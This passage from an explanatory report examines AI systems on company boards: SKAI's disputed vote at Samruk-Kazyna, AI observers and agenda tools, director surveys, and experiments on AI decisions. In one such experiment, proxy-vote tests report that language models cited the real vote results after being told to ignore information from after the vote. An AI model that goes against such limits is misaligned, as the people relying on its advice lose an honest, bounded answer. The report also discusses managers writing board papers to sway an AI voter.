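"Practically all" allows for a vote against or an abstention, but Ospanov does not seem to have identified one. No reported vote by SKAI appears to have been decisive. The board decides by simple majority. Assuming SKAI's vote counts, with six humans present it could change the result only if they split three to three. After Dossayev joined, with all seven humans present, it could do so only if they split four to three in favour, because a vote against from SKAI would then produce a tie. Neither split is likely on a board whose members vote for nearly everything.

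High agreement does not prove that SKAI is a rubber stamp. Managers have usually prepared a proposal before it reaches the board, and a committee has often reviewed it, so they will already have dropped many of the bad ones. A careful human director might also vote yes nearly every time.

Another possible explanation is that the fund trained SKAI on the board's own decisions since 2008. If earlier boards approved most proposals, SKAI may have learned to approve them by default. The published record does not show whether SKAI examined each proposal and found it sound or had simply learned to say yes.

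The annual report lists major matters the board considered in 2025, including the fund's action plan for 2026 to 2030, its 2026 budget, a bond issue and the sale of an interest in a large industrial enterprise. It dates the decision on how to sell that interest to the end of 2025, when SKAI was already a member, but does not show how SKAI voted on this or any other item.

### Whether the fund counts SKAI's vote

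Two weeks after the first meeting, the fund described a much more limited role for SKAI. In an official reply, published on 1 November in BAQ.KZ's *ИИ в "Самрук-Казына"* (2025), the fund said that SKAI takes part as an analytical and consultative tool and that the minutes record its "vote" only as an analytical position. Only the decisions of the human members have legal force.

According to the reply, SKAI has no *reshayushchiy golos*. This Russian phrase translates literally as "deciding vote", but Russian speakers commonly use it for an ordinary vote that counts, as opposed to a consultative voice. Given the rest of the reply, it means that SKAI's vote is not counted at all, rather than that SKAI lacks only a casting vote in a tie.

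This is hard to reconcile with the October announcement of a member "with voting rights". The annual report does not settle the matter either. It lists SKAI's election and attendance alongside those of the human members, but omits SKAI from the members' biographies and elsewhere describes AI as a way to analyse data and prepare recommendations for the board.

SKAI probably produces a "for" or "against" that the secretary writes in the minutes but nobody adds to the total. This would reconcile the statements and make SKAI an adviser. The November reply is the best evidence for this reading because it is the only statement that addresses the legal effect of the vote. However, the fund had a reason to play the vote down by then, since the appointment had started a public argument about whether it was lawful.

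Even an uncounted vote may influence the directors. If they see SKAI's conclusion before they vote, anyone who disagrees has to oppose a position already on record. Arman Seidakhmetov, a corporate lawyer quoted by BAQ.KZ, complained that the algorithm has the influence while the humans carry the risk. He also expected its role to grow from adviser to participant to full member. There is no sign of that so far, and if anything the fund has moved the other way, first announcing a voting member and later describing an analytical tool.

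### The regulator's finding

In January 2026 QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, published a letter from Kazakhstan's financial regulator, the Agency for Regulation and Development of the Financial Market. QAMS had asked whether the AI system's appointment to the board was lawful. The regulator answered that Article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be board members, according to *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, an article by the Russian state news agency TASS.

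In its letter, the regulator also wrote that the rule is mandatory and applies to every joint-stock company, regardless of who owns it or whether the state has a stake. This answers the most promising defence, that Samruk-Kazyna is a special case. The regulator added that the fund's governance code has no provisions on AI, and that an independent director must be a human with professional judgement and personal responsibility.

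The government had already taken the opposite view by approving SKAI's appointment in a formal resolution, which the fund cited as the legal basis. The AI ministry said that such projects stay within existing law because SKAI only assists and does not replace a human. But a government resolution normally ranks below a statute, so the approval does not obviously answer the regulator's point. And if SKAI only assists, it is hard to see why the fund needed to elect it to the board.

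The fund could still argue that its own statute permits the appointment, since a regulator's letter is not a court judgment. QAMS had also asked the Prosecutor General's office for a legal assessment. The dispute may not matter much for the board's past decisions. Any decision that all the human directors voted for had a majority with or without SKAI. A legal challenge would have a much better chance against a decision on which the humans had split evenly, if there was one.

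### The pilot after January 2026

SKAI stayed on the board after the regulator's letter. KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025), a stock exchange notice from December, said the board had eight people after Dossayev's election. He left in March 2026, and the government elected a replacement in April. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) again gave the total as eight people, although one of the eight was SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's web page for the current board, also titled *Board of Directors*, lists SKAI last, after the replacement and the six other humans.

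The fund called SKAI a pilot in its reply of November 2025, and Birchall, citing a Hong Kong stock exchange filing, reports that SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. The fund does not seem to have announced an end date for the pilot or a test of its success. Its last published board evaluation, which the directors carried out in 2025, covers their work in 2024, before SKAI joined. The fund hires an outside consultant to evaluate the board at least once every three years, so a future review could cover SKAI.

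Zhakupov, the executive who had promoted SKAI most publicly, no longer runs Samruk-Kazyna. Kazakhstan's anti-corruption service detained him and others on 12 November 2026 on suspicion of corruption-related crimes, according to Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026). The government appointed Kassymbek in his place on 1 December. The same day, the Atyrau newspaper Aq Zhaiyq reported in *«Встал не на те рельсы и поехал в обратную сторону»* that President Tokayev had criticised the fund for protectionism, overstaffing and the imitation of reform.

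No report links SKAI to the investigation, and the alleged offences may never have come before the board, so it would be unfair to count the case as a failure by SKAI. An AI system that reads board papers cannot detect what managers leave out of them. But Zhakupov made some of the strongest claims about SKAI, and his successor may have less interest in keeping it.

### How the two cases compare

| | VITAL | SKAI |
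|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Not a director; other members treated it as an observer | Elected by the government, but unlawfully according to the financial regulator |
| Scope | Investments in life-science companies | Everything on the agenda of a large state fund |
| Effect on outcomes | The firm says it made no investment without VITAL's approval | No reported decisive vote; the fund says the vote has no legal force |
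| Independent evidence | None found for the firm's claims about its results | A regulator's view on legality; attendance and votes reported only by the fund |

If both organisations are telling the truth, VITAL had far more power than SKAI, although its official position was much weaker. SKAI has a government resolution, a place in the annual report and an attendance record, while VITAL had little beyond a press release and the partners' agreement to listen to it.

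Deep Knowledge Ventures could have complied with a law that barred only votes by taking VITAL off the board and no longer calling its approval a vote, while still rejecting every company VITAL did not approve. At Samruk-Kazyna, if the November reply is accurate, a bar would change the published list of directors and the wording of the minutes, but probably not the decisions.

VITAL's results would also be easier to check than SKAI's. VITAL judged one company at a time, and after some years an outsider could see which companies had done well. SKAI votes on budgets, plans and internal rules, and it is much harder to tell whether approving one of those was right. Samruk-Kazyna could still publish SKAI's conclusions beside the board's decisions, leaving out confidential deals. Readers could then see whether SKAI ever voted against a proposal, and whether the directors changed anything when it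 did.

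## How have boards used AI systems without giving them a vote?

Most directors who use AI in their board work ask it to summarise long papers, draft messages or take notes. A few organisations have given an AI system a name and a standing role as an observer or adviser. The best-known is Aiden Insight, a non-voting observer at International Holding Company (IHC) in Abu Dhabi. The evidence about how directors use everyday tools is better than the evidence about whether any of the named systems has improved a board's decisions.

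### An unconfirmed case in Sweden

Sweden may also have an AI-based board member, but no reliable account of one has surfaced in Swedish or English. No reliable source confirms who appointed it or when, what it may say or do, whether software enforces any limits on it, or whether it has contributed anything. AI Sweden is the country's national AI centre, not an AI system on a board.

If a Swedish company did appoint such a system, the system could not be a director under Swedish law, but the company could probably still use it at board meetings. Freshfields, an international law firm, explains that in most European jurisdictions an AI system may be a board observer without voting rights or a decision-support tool, as long as humans make the final decision. A company could call either of these an "AI board member", so the title alone would reveal little about the system's role.

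### Aiden Insight and Alice Ing

Fortune (2024) reported in February that IHC, the most valuable company in the United Arab Emirates according to Board Agenda, was adding an AI-powered observer called Aiden to its board. G42, an Emirati AI company, had developed the system with Microsoft. IHC said Aiden would help the board make decisions but gave it no vote. Unless the directors have privately agreed to something like VITAL's veto, they can approve a deal even if Aiden's analysis is unfavorable.

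Kole, who advises companies on governance, thought the appointment could change boards and their regulators worldwide and was surprised it attracted so little attention. She told Board Agenda that regulators should look at companies that in effect use AI as a director. Her concern about accountability is harder to dismiss than this call for scrutiny, since an observer without a vote decides nothing and so arguably leaves a regulator little to control.

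Suppose an AI observer tells a board that the price of a shipping company is 20% too high. The directors cut their offer, and the seller sells to a rival. The minutes correctly record that humans made the decision, but shareholders who want to know why the company lost the deal would also need to see the AI system's estimate and the data behind it. If nobody kept them, the directors might struggle to explain their decision.

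Axios' *AI shakes up corporate boards* (2024) reported in April that the most aggressive companies were appointing AI bots as observers, and that most boards lacked the expertise to guide their companies' AI strategies. About 20 months later, The Irish Times' *What happens when an AI joins the board of directors* (2025) still described AI observers as at an early stage, with many legal questions unresolved. Observers may have become more common since, but they did not spread quickly at first.

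Caroline Spillane, who runs the Institute of Directors in Ireland, told the newspaper that board members have a responsibility to understand such technology even though it is new. She said the chair and the company secretary (the officer who looks after a board's procedures) should make sure they do. Directors would need to know at least what information an observer like Aiden has and lacks. A system that has read only the board papers may notice that two of them give different figures for next year's sales, but it cannot tell which is right. It might be able to tell if it can also read the company's order book.

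In 2024, according to Bana and Julka, the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales, an Australian industry association, introduced a virtual adviser named Alice Ing, whose initials are AI. "Adviser" is a clearer title than "board member" because people don't expect an adviser to vote. However, the human name may encourage directors to treat the software as a colleague with opinions of its own.

Neither appointment is strong evidence that an AI observer or adviser is useful. An organisation can announce an appointment before the system has attended a meeting, and IHC's announcement also gave G42 and Microsoft publicity for their technology. Better evidence would be how often the directors changed a plan after hearing from the system, and whether they were later glad they had.

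### Lloyds Banking Group's tool for preparing meetings

In April 2026, the British bank Lloyds became the first company in the FTSE 100 to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board, according to Birchall. (The FTSE 100 is an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange.) Others may have used one earlier without saying so.

The bank's executives and directors reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and analyse material before high-level meetings. They also hope it will reduce human bias. Bana and Julka describe the agent as a pilot. Index.vn's *AI could become a board member in future corporations* reports that the agent runs on a platform from Board Intelligence, which makes AI software for boards, but the article is a weak source for this.

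An AI tool that helps plan a board's agenda can affect a decision before anyone votes. For example, a tool might suggest that a bank's board spend 40 minutes of an hour-long meeting on a new mobile app and five on rising losses on car loans. The directors would keep all their votes, but they might not have time to notice that the losses are serious. If the tool leaves the loans off the agenda, the board may not vote on them at all.

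The chair can correct a bad agenda far more easily than a bad decision. But people are better at judging the items in front of them than at noticing what is missing, so the chair would have to think about what the board should discuss before looking at the tool's suggestions. A law against AI votes would not affect this use of AI.

It is also hard to know whether the tool reduces bias. Lloyds would need to compare the directors' judgements on similar proposals with and without the tool. Asking the directors whether they feel less biased would be much easier but would show very little.

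### Diligent's "AI Board Member"

Diligent makes software that directors use to share documents and run meetings. In 2026 it introduced AI Board Member, a tool for human directors. Index.vn describes it as a persona that can take the point of view of a cybersecurity expert, a geopolitical analyst or an activist investor (one who buys shares in a company to press for changes).

Diligent's chief executive, Brian Stafford, told Birchall that clients had asked for a Middle East expert, a sustainability expert and a futurist. He expects AI specialists to fill gaps in directors' knowledge and make boards less dependent on outside advisers.

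A persona can change which questions the software generates, but it does not by itself give the software new facts. If a company plans to move its customer records to a new supplier, software with a cybersecurity persona might generate a question about how quickly the company could restore the records after an attack. The software has no information about whether the company's backups work unless someone has tested them and entered the results. A human specialist could ask to see the test results, and might refuse to give an opinion without them.

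Stafford also described how some executives and directors already use AI, though it is unclear whether they all use Diligent's product:

- One chief executive has it play an activist investor, to provide a dissenting voice.
- A director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks it to argue against every deal.
- Some executives create digital replicas of their colleagues to rehearse difficult boardroom discussions.

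Asking AI to oppose every deal is probably the safest of these. Because it always objects, directors learn nothing from the objection itself and have to judge the reasons. If one reason is that the target's largest customer can leave in June, they can check the contract. By contrast, the partners treated VITAL's approval as a verdict. Directors may, however, get used to the objections and stop reading them.

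The replicas could help or harm a board. A chief executive who learns from a rehearsal that one director will ask about debt can bring better figures, but she could also rewrite the presentation so that the question never comes up. A tool that predicts directors' objections may be more useful to her than to the board that is supposed to supervise her.

Another chief executive told Stafford that he would immediately replace a couple of his board members with AI and asked whether the AI could cost half what he paid them. He said he wanted to make them nervous. Birchall thinks the remark was partly a joke, but replacing directors with software could shift power even if the software never voted.

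If non-voting AI advisers replace two of a board's five directors, a motion needs two of three votes to pass instead of three of five. A chief executive who kept his seat on the board would then need one ally instead of two. He would also have fewer people supervising him, and might have chosen the software that replaced the two directors.

According to Index.vn, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala has an AI system called Maia that supports its investment committee. If so, Maia's work resembles VITAL's more than Aiden's, but nothing indicates that it has a veto.

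### What the people selling and criticising these tools think

Even some people who sell AI to boards do not want it to vote. Pippa Begg, the chief executive of Board Intelligence, told Birchall that AI might eventually sit in on meetings and interrupt when the directors seem to be falling into a trap, but she called a formal vote "a dangerous leap". Her view deserves some weight because her company would presumably benefit if boards relied more on AI. However, the company sells AI as an adviser, so opposing a vote loses it little business.

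Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, the company that administers board meetings, is enthusiastic about AI as an adviser. She thinks it takes emotion, stress and bias out of a discussion and can point out when a director appears to be ignoring the evidence. She also described a director she has known for years who now asks questions they would never have asked before. Better questions are a more believable benefit than the removal of bias, because AI systems can have biases of their own, and better questions would help a board even if some of the software's answers were wrong.

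Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers worries that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely heavily on a tool few of them understand. He also asks how a board could test whether an algorithm's answer is right. Odgers recruits human directors, so his commercial interest is the opposite of Begg's.

These views conflict less than they seem to. A director who asks AI for the best case against a merger brings an extra argument to the meeting. But if all the directors ask the same system whether to approve the merger, they may arrive with the same answer and take their agreement as evidence that it is right.

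### The Norwegian survey of 777 board members

The most detailed evidence on ordinary practice comes from a survey summarised in *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms* (Kragh, 2026). DIG, a research centre at the Norwegian School of Economics, ran the survey with the consultancy KPMG and Orgbrain, which makes software for boards. The 777 respondents were active board members who together held more than 2,100 seats.

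Three out of four used AI in their board work. Some relied on it every day to prepare, analyse and gather information, while others used it only for narrow tasks such as summarising papers or drafting an agenda.

Nearly four out of five users, or about 60% of everyone in the survey, said AI saved them time preparing for meetings. Far fewer used it to manage risk, plan for different scenarios or analyse finances, and they saw less benefit from those uses. The researchers also found that boards in every group did not want AI as a decision-maker.

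The 75% figure may be too high, because board members who use AI may have been keener to answer a survey about it. Kragh's own conclusion refers to "engaged" board members. If users were twice as likely as non-users to respond, the true share of users would be 60%, which is still a majority. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since a random sample of Norwegian board members this size would have a margin of error of only about three percentage points.

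The survey also found that most boards had no rules on what information members could give to AI tools. Many boards had never had AI on their agenda, and few organisations supplied or approved any tools. Members therefore chose their own, often public services or ones they paid for themselves, and put sensitive board papers into them without the organisation knowing. The heaviest users shared the most data, although they were also the most worried about security and transparency.

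Kragh reports that members of boards with guidelines mostly followed them. Some may have been reluctant to admit breaking them, but this still suggests that a simple written rule could help. Members said they wanted secure tools approved by the board, clear guidelines and training more than better technology. Orgbrain and KPMG could both profit from meeting these requests, but the requests are reasonable responses to the problems members described.

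Large companies were the only group in which formal guidelines were at all common. Start-up boards used AI intensively out of necessity, and public-sector boards used it cautiously. Civil-society boards used it little and had almost no formal rules for it. Many associations and charitable foundations presumably resemble this last group. A general bar on AI votes would change almost nothing for them, but a rule about which papers members may upload to a chatbot could matter as soon as any member started using one.

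Directors' private use of AI can also affect a board's decision more than a single AI vote would. Suppose four of seven directors separately upload the same proposal to the same chatbot, and each gets the answer that the main risk is the exchange rate. Those four, a majority of the board, spend the meeting on currency hedging, and nobody asks whether customers want the product. The minutes contain no record that AI was used. If the board had instead invited the system as an observer, all seven directors would at least have known where the idea came from.

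### The survey of 400 directors and executives

Board Intelligence surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and chief financial officers. Birchall reports that 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should keep making as AI improves. The company supplies AI software to boards, so it has an interest in showing that directors take the subject seriously.

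The 49% refers to directors, who were only some of the people surveyed. If there were 200 of them, for example, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points even with a perfectly random sample, so the true figure could be over half.

This may differ from the finding in Norway, where many boards had never discussed AI, partly because the surveys reached different boards. The Norwegian survey included charities and start-ups as well as large companies, while people who answer a survey by a supplier of board software may come from boards that already pay attention to AI. A director might also count a brief conversation as an active review.

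*How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, from the business school INSEAD, presents research suggesting that most directors still see AI as peripheral to their work. This fits the Norwegian results, because a director can use AI every week to shorten board papers and still think it has little to do with governing a company.

The 49% would include a board that reviewed the question and kept every decision for humans, as well as one that planned to hand some decisions to software. It therefore does not mean that half of boards are preparing to let AI make decisions.

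## Do AI systems make good board decisions?

No published study seems to show whether giving an AI system a vote improves a real board's decisions. The nearest evidence comes from teachers ranking essays, managers at an Austrian shoe company, a simulated board, past shareholder votes and a small office shop. In several of these tests, AI systems used documents more thoroughly than people did or suggested options that people had missed. It is harder to tell whether their judgement was good. In the one test where they were asked the same question repeatedly, their answers often changed.

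### One AI vote among three

In the essay-ranking experiment by Zheng and colleagues, two teachers and an AI system each had one vote. They first read the essays separately for 15 minutes. They then presented their rankings in random order, discussed the differences for up to 15 minutes and voted separately. If all three had disagreed about a place in the ranking, the group would have resumed its discussion and voted again, but this never happened.

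Nine of the ten groups finished with the ranking the AI system had proposed at the start. In the tenth, the system changed its ranking after both teachers suggested it. Much of this was agreement rather than influence, because nine of the 20 teachers had already chosen the system's ranking on their own. The figures imply that in eight groups, at least two of the three members favored the system's ranking before anyone spoke.

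In seven groups, one teacher agreed with the AI system and the other was outnumbered. Five of those seven dissenters switched to the majority's ranking, and the other two moved closer to it. Dissenters often said that their colleague, not the software, had persuaded them. But one began to doubt herself when she saw that the system's ranking exactly matched her colleague's. Half of the 20 teachers found the system more credible because it had learned from about a thousand essays.

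Besides counting toward the result, an AI system's vote on a board may therefore make a lone dissenter feel outnumbered. But a third human might have put just as much pressure on the dissenting teachers. Zheng and colleagues ran no all-human groups, so they couldn't separate the effect of the AI system from the ordinary effect of being outvoted.

All but one of the teachers thought the system had contributed something useful. Twelve appreciated its questions, which made them reconsider their reasons. Some also liked that it took no account of rank. One teacher estimated that the opinions of senior colleagues normally carried more than 90% of the weight in such decisions, and another praised the system for not seeming afraid to give its opinion.

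The teachers resented arguing with the system. It repeated itself, and they felt less heard by it than by the other teacher. Some supported giving it an equal vote, some would accept this on conditions, and some opposed it. Eleven of the 20 preferred the system to work like an assistant.

The complaints about how the 2023 system conversed are probably out of date, because it filled in prepared templates and could only answer "I don't know" to many questions outside them. The pressure on dissenters is less likely to have gone away, and a system that argues well might increase it.

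The experiment also could not measure whether a group chose the right ranking, since teachers can reasonably disagree about essays. The scoring model's results closely matched human graders' in a separate check, reaching 0.815 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the model was trained on a large set of essays that people had already graded on the same assignment. Nobody has a comparable set of graded mergers, and most companies would not complete enough mergers to create one.

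### ChatGPT in a shoe company's meetings

Researchers who later used AI in working companies did not give it a vote. For *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves (2025) spent about a year with Giesswein, an Austrian family firm that makes wool sneakers and has $85 million in annual revenue. Despite the article's title, they joined meetings of the executive team, which runs the company, not those of a supervisory board. The work began in October 2023 with the then-current version of ChatGPT.

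The executives were making large decisions at the time. They had decided to close the firm's Austrian factory and outsource all production, to sell a sewing plant in Slovakia and to enter the American market. Stadler and Reeves tried three ways of using ChatGPT:

- Before a meeting, they entered the agenda and asked which questions the team should discuss.
- During a meeting, they wrote prompts about points the executives had just raised.
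- After a meeting, they used it to answer the executives' remaining questions, such as how to enter the American market.

The executives found ChatGPT's suggestions commonplace when it was given only the agenda or a question. The results were much better when an experienced human adviser wrote the prompts and followed up on the answers. When the team discussed its underused production line, for example, ChatGPT listed other products the firm could make from the same wool, including blankets, which the executives had already considered.

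The executives liked the interruptions. The two brothers who run the firm and their colleagues had worked together for decades and could almost finish each other's sentences. Waiting for ChatGPT and reading its long lists made them stop and think. This was especially useful when they discussed the factory, which had stood at the company's headquarters for more than 50 years and was an emotional subject for everyone.

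The same long lists caused the study's clearest failure. Before an announcement, ChatGPT listed many matters for the team to deal with but left out the legal implications. The executives might normally have raised these themselves, but they had come to rely on the list being complete. They found a solution afterwards. A tool like the one Lloyds uses to plan agendas could cause the same kind of omission.

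The evidence that ChatGPT helped comes mostly from interviews with the two brothers, who had agreed to the experiment and were judging their own meetings. The study had no similar company without ChatGPT to compare with Giesswein, and it is too early to know whether closing the factory was wise. Reeves also chairs a research institute at Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice from outsiders with experience in strategy. The study's conclusion that AI works best alongside such an outsider suits the firm's commercial interests, although it may still be true.

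A study of larger firms found a benefit similar to what the teachers liked about their AI colleague. Aalto University's *Public shaming and stigma prevent business leaders from leveraging artificial intelligence* describes Natalia Vuori's research on seven management teams at three industrial and technology companies, based on 78 interviews and 18 observed meetings. In her view, a strong personality often steers an executive team, and AI tools weaken that influence and reduce political debate in the early stages of a decision. This improves the discussion, but a team that discusses a decision well can still make a bad one.

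### A board made up of AI agents

The most favourable result for AI comes from a simulation in which the AI board had no human members. Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025), of the Wharton School and INSEAD, compared six groups of human executives with one board of chatbots in *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* According to INSEAD's abstract, the AI agents discussed the case with one another, followed standard board procedure and shared a structured memory of the meeting.

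Every board received the same agenda and business case, and the researchers kept a transcript of each two-hour meeting. According to Stern's *Aye, robot* (2026), human experts and AI assessors then judged the boards on eight criteria: the quality of the decision, its practicality, collective learning, directors' participation, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of discussion and the chair's performance.

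The AI board did better on almost every criterion. Assessors complained that the human executives kept returning to the same points, made little use of the papers they were given and rarely set concrete targets. The chatbots quoted figures from the documents, noticed when two figures were inconsistent and finished with clear decisions and next steps. They did worse on the informal and personal parts of governance, such as building trust.

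Several of these headings suit software particularly well, because a chatbot always reads the board papers and doesn't interrupt other members unless it was designed to. Decision quality is the most important heading, but the assessors judged it from the meeting alone, without any later results. They criticised the human boards for hesitating, though hesitating is sometimes correct. If a company has no reliable estimate of demand in Brazil, a board that postpones a $50 million factory there may decide better than one that approves it with a detailed timetable.

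The researchers also tested only one AI board. Running it 50 times on the same case could have shown whether it kept reaching the same decision. AI assessors may prefer text that resembles their own, but the human experts also preferred the AI board, so such a preference cannot explain the whole result.

The researchers concluded that AI boards would not replace human ones but could already help with planning, by rehearsing a discussion or testing options. Yakubovich told Stern he could not see when people would ever be sure that AI would avoid major or obvious mistakes. He also said that a single mistake can escalate quickly. The simulation supports using chatbots to prepare for a meeting, but it is weaker evidence for giving one a vote alongside humans, because no board in the study included both humans and chatbots.

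The same article cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% believed AI could offer better counsel than at least one of their directors. This is a low bar, since on a board of ten AI would only have to beat the director whose advice the chief executive valued least. The poll also measures only chief executives' opinions, and a director whose advice is unwelcome may be doing the job properly.

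An earlier experiment at Cambridge did measure how well an AI ran a simulated company. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research human vs AI CEOs* reports that it involved 344 participants between February and July 2024. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, they were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. They made a chief executive's decisions in a game based on the American car industry, with more than 500,000 possible combinations of decisions in each round. They had to raise the company's market value and last as long as possible before a virtual board fired them. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game and did better than the humans on the main business figures, but it coped badly with market shocks.

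Models have improved considerably since 2024, so GPT-4o's trouble with shocks may be weak evidence about current systems. The experiment's design is still useful because it measured players by results in the game, such as how long they kept the job, rather than by someone's judgment of a discussion. Before giving an AI system a vote, a board would want to know how the system performs when conditions differ from those of the past ten years.

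### How language models voted in old proxy contests

The largest recent test of AI voting examined voting by shareholders, not directors. In a proxy contest, an activist investor proposes its own candidates for a company's board, and shareholders choose between them and the company's candidates. Many large investors pay a proxy adviser to recommend how to vote, and the two biggest advisers are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

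In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity on 49 contested votes from 2023 to 2025. Most such contests are over rival directors, but the sample also allowed campaigns against a transaction. They told each model to act as an analyst advising investors, use only information available before the vote, and recommend management, the activist or a split. They ran the same prompt on three days in the winter of 2026.

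| | For the activist | For the company | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| Claude | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini | 35% | 23% | 42% |
| Perplexity | 52% | 41% | 7% |
| The four models combined, as reported | 45% | 37% | 18% |
| ISS, three-year average | 36% | 56% | 8% |
| Glass Lewis, three-year average | 42% | 55% | 3% |
| Actual results of the 49 votes | 14% | 59% | 27% |

The models backed the activist outright more than three times as often as activists won outright. The difference is smaller if partial victories count, since activists won at least one seat in 41% of the contests and the models recommended giving them at least one in 63%. A simple average of the four models gives 33% for the company, but the reported combined figure is 37%, so the consultants must have combined the answers in some other way.

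The comparison with ISS and Glass Lewis is inexact because their three-year averages cover all proxy fights in the period, while the models judged only the 49 contests. One of the advisers may have supported activists in those contests more often than the models did. If so, the models' apparent bias towards activists would partly reflect which contests were in the sample.

The models could disagree with the advisers without being wrong. ECGI's *Can AI be an unbiased proxy advisor?* points out that ISS and Glass Lewis sell consulting services to some of the companies whose proposals they assess, and people have long questioned whether their recommendations are unbiased. The shareholders' own vote isn't a reliable standard either, because shareholders can keep a bad board. To find out whether the models chose well, someone would have to follow the companies for several years, and even then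 could not see what the losing candidates would have done.

Some answers referred to the real result as confirmation of their recommendation, although the models had been prompted to ignore anything after a date shortly before the vote. Access to the results should have made the models' recommendations match them more often, so the true gap between the models and the shareholders may be larger than the test found.

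Kekst CNC, the consultancy that ran the test, advises companies on communications and is well known for helping them fight activists. A report that AI favours activists gives companies a reason to hire the consultancy. Its numbers may still be right, but it had more reason to publish this result than the opposite one.

Ervine (2026), in *Proxy Voting*, reports a different objection from the founder of Pennant AI, who called the 45% figure "the wrong scoreboard". He argued that an AI system should follow each investor's voting policy, so a long-term index fund and a fund that trades on corporate events might rightly get different answers. Ervine adds that the default answers are still informative about small investors, who may simply ask a chatbot how to vote. For boards, the founder's argument raises the awkward question of who would write the policy. If the largest shareholder wrote it,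 the AI system's vote could amount to a second vote for that shareholder's representative.

### The same question on another day

The consultancy also found that in 38% of the contests, a model changed its recommendation at least once when given the same prompt again. This should probably worry boards more than the activist figures. A human director may also change her mind, but she can usually explain why. If an AI system had a vote, the board would need a rule about which answer counted. Otherwise, the person operating the system could keep asking until it gave the answer they wanted.

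Taking the majority of, say, 11 answers would make the vote steadier but not better informed, because all 11 would come from the same model and much the same documents.

The models relied heavily on proxy advisers' conclusions. They cited an adviser's support as a reason in 71% of the answers that backed the company and 58% of those that backed the activist. Claude cited the advisers in nearly every answer that favoured management. An investor who consulted ISS, a proxy adviser, and then asked Claude for a second opinion might therefore not get an independent one.

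The AI systems also relied on what companies and activists had published about themselves. In *How is AI reshaping shareholder activism communications?* (Giblin, 2026), Nick Capuano of Kekst CNC said that companies or activists controlled half of the cited sources, such as press releases, company websites and regulatory filings. Major business publications made up only 6%. He thinks activists did well because they write more sharply and choose figures that show a company underperforming, while companies often complain about the activist's manners.

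He advises companies to respond with more bullet points, clearer claims and probably more material. Estin and colleagues suggest testing whether a company could "flood the zone" with press releases that the models would treat as credible. This would be easier still on a board, because managers write most of the papers that directors read. A chief executive who knew what wording swayed the AI system could write every paper to win its vote. Good writing can mislead human directors too, but a chief executive can't privately test 20 drafts on them first.

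A system built for the purpose may do better than a general chatbot. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) describes a predictive system designed to recommend the votes that would most increase a company's value. The researchers found that it beat both ISS and Glass Lewis by a substantial margin on that measure. They present it as a benchmark rather than as instructions to shareholders, because some investors also care about environmental or social aims. The result is encouraging for decisions with one agreed and measurable goal, but boards often have to decide how much profit to give up for something else, and foundations have no share price to measure.

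Large investors are already using AI in shareholder voting while its merits are still debated. In January 2026, JPMorgan stopped subscribing to proxy advisers and began using its own AI system to guide its votes. Those votes help elect boards, so AI would still have some influence over who becomes a director even if it were barred from serving as one.

### When an AI system can spend the money

In most of these tests, nobody had to act on the AI system's answer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) went further and let the company's Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. Claude chose what to sell, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and it did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15.

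A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of this to procedures, such as making Claude check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. When an employee proposed locking in a price for onions to be delivered months later, both agents were willing to agree until another employee pointed out that American law bans onion futures.

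Running a snack shop is very different from serving on a board. The shop's decisions were small and frequent, and most of its customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing it. But the onion case is directly relevant to AI board members, because a board exists partly to catch managers' mistakes, and two systems built on similar models may make the same ones. If a company's managers used one model to prepare an acquisition and the AI system on its board used a close relative of that model, the AI system's approval would add very little evidence that the acquisition was sound.

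### What nobody has measured

The evidence from real boards is mostly anecdotal. INSEAD Knowledge describes an Austrian chair, under a changed name, who asked a language model to simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition. The exercise helped his board conclude that the deal was too risky, and managers have included scenarios in their proposals ever since, which may well be an improvement. The board never bought the company, so nobody can say whether the deal would have failed. The same problem weakens VITAL's claimed record of avoiding bad investments.

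A comparison group would help, but boards make too few large decisions for a simple trial. Suppose half of all acquisitions succeed and an AI system would raise this to 60%, a large improvement. To detect that difference by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need nearly 400 acquisitions by boards with the system and as many by boards without it. The results would take several more years, and by then the model would be obsolete.

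Testing the forecasts on which decisions rest would be more practical. A proposal to open a warehouse, for example, normally estimates its cost and first-year sales. Directors could write down their own estimates before and after seeing the AI system's, and the company could compare all of them with the outcome. A board with 30 such forecasts a year would learn something within two years about whose estimates are more accurate. It would also find out whether the directors improved the system's estimates or merely copied them.

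In an experiment reported in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), executives who consulted ChatGPT about share prices made more optimistic and less accurate predictions than those who talked to their peers. Share prices are very hard to predict, and the models of mid-2025 are already old, so the result may not hold for decisions about a warehouse. But unlike the Giesswein study and the INSEAD simulation, the experiment had both a comparison group and a known outcome.

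Forecasts cover only the part of a decision that has a right answer. Two trustees of a cancer charity may agree on how many lives a screening programme and a new laboratory would each probably save, but still disagree about whether to help patients now or later. The outcome will not show which trustee voted correctly, and it would not show whether an AI system had voted correctly either.

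## Who would answer for an AI system's vote?

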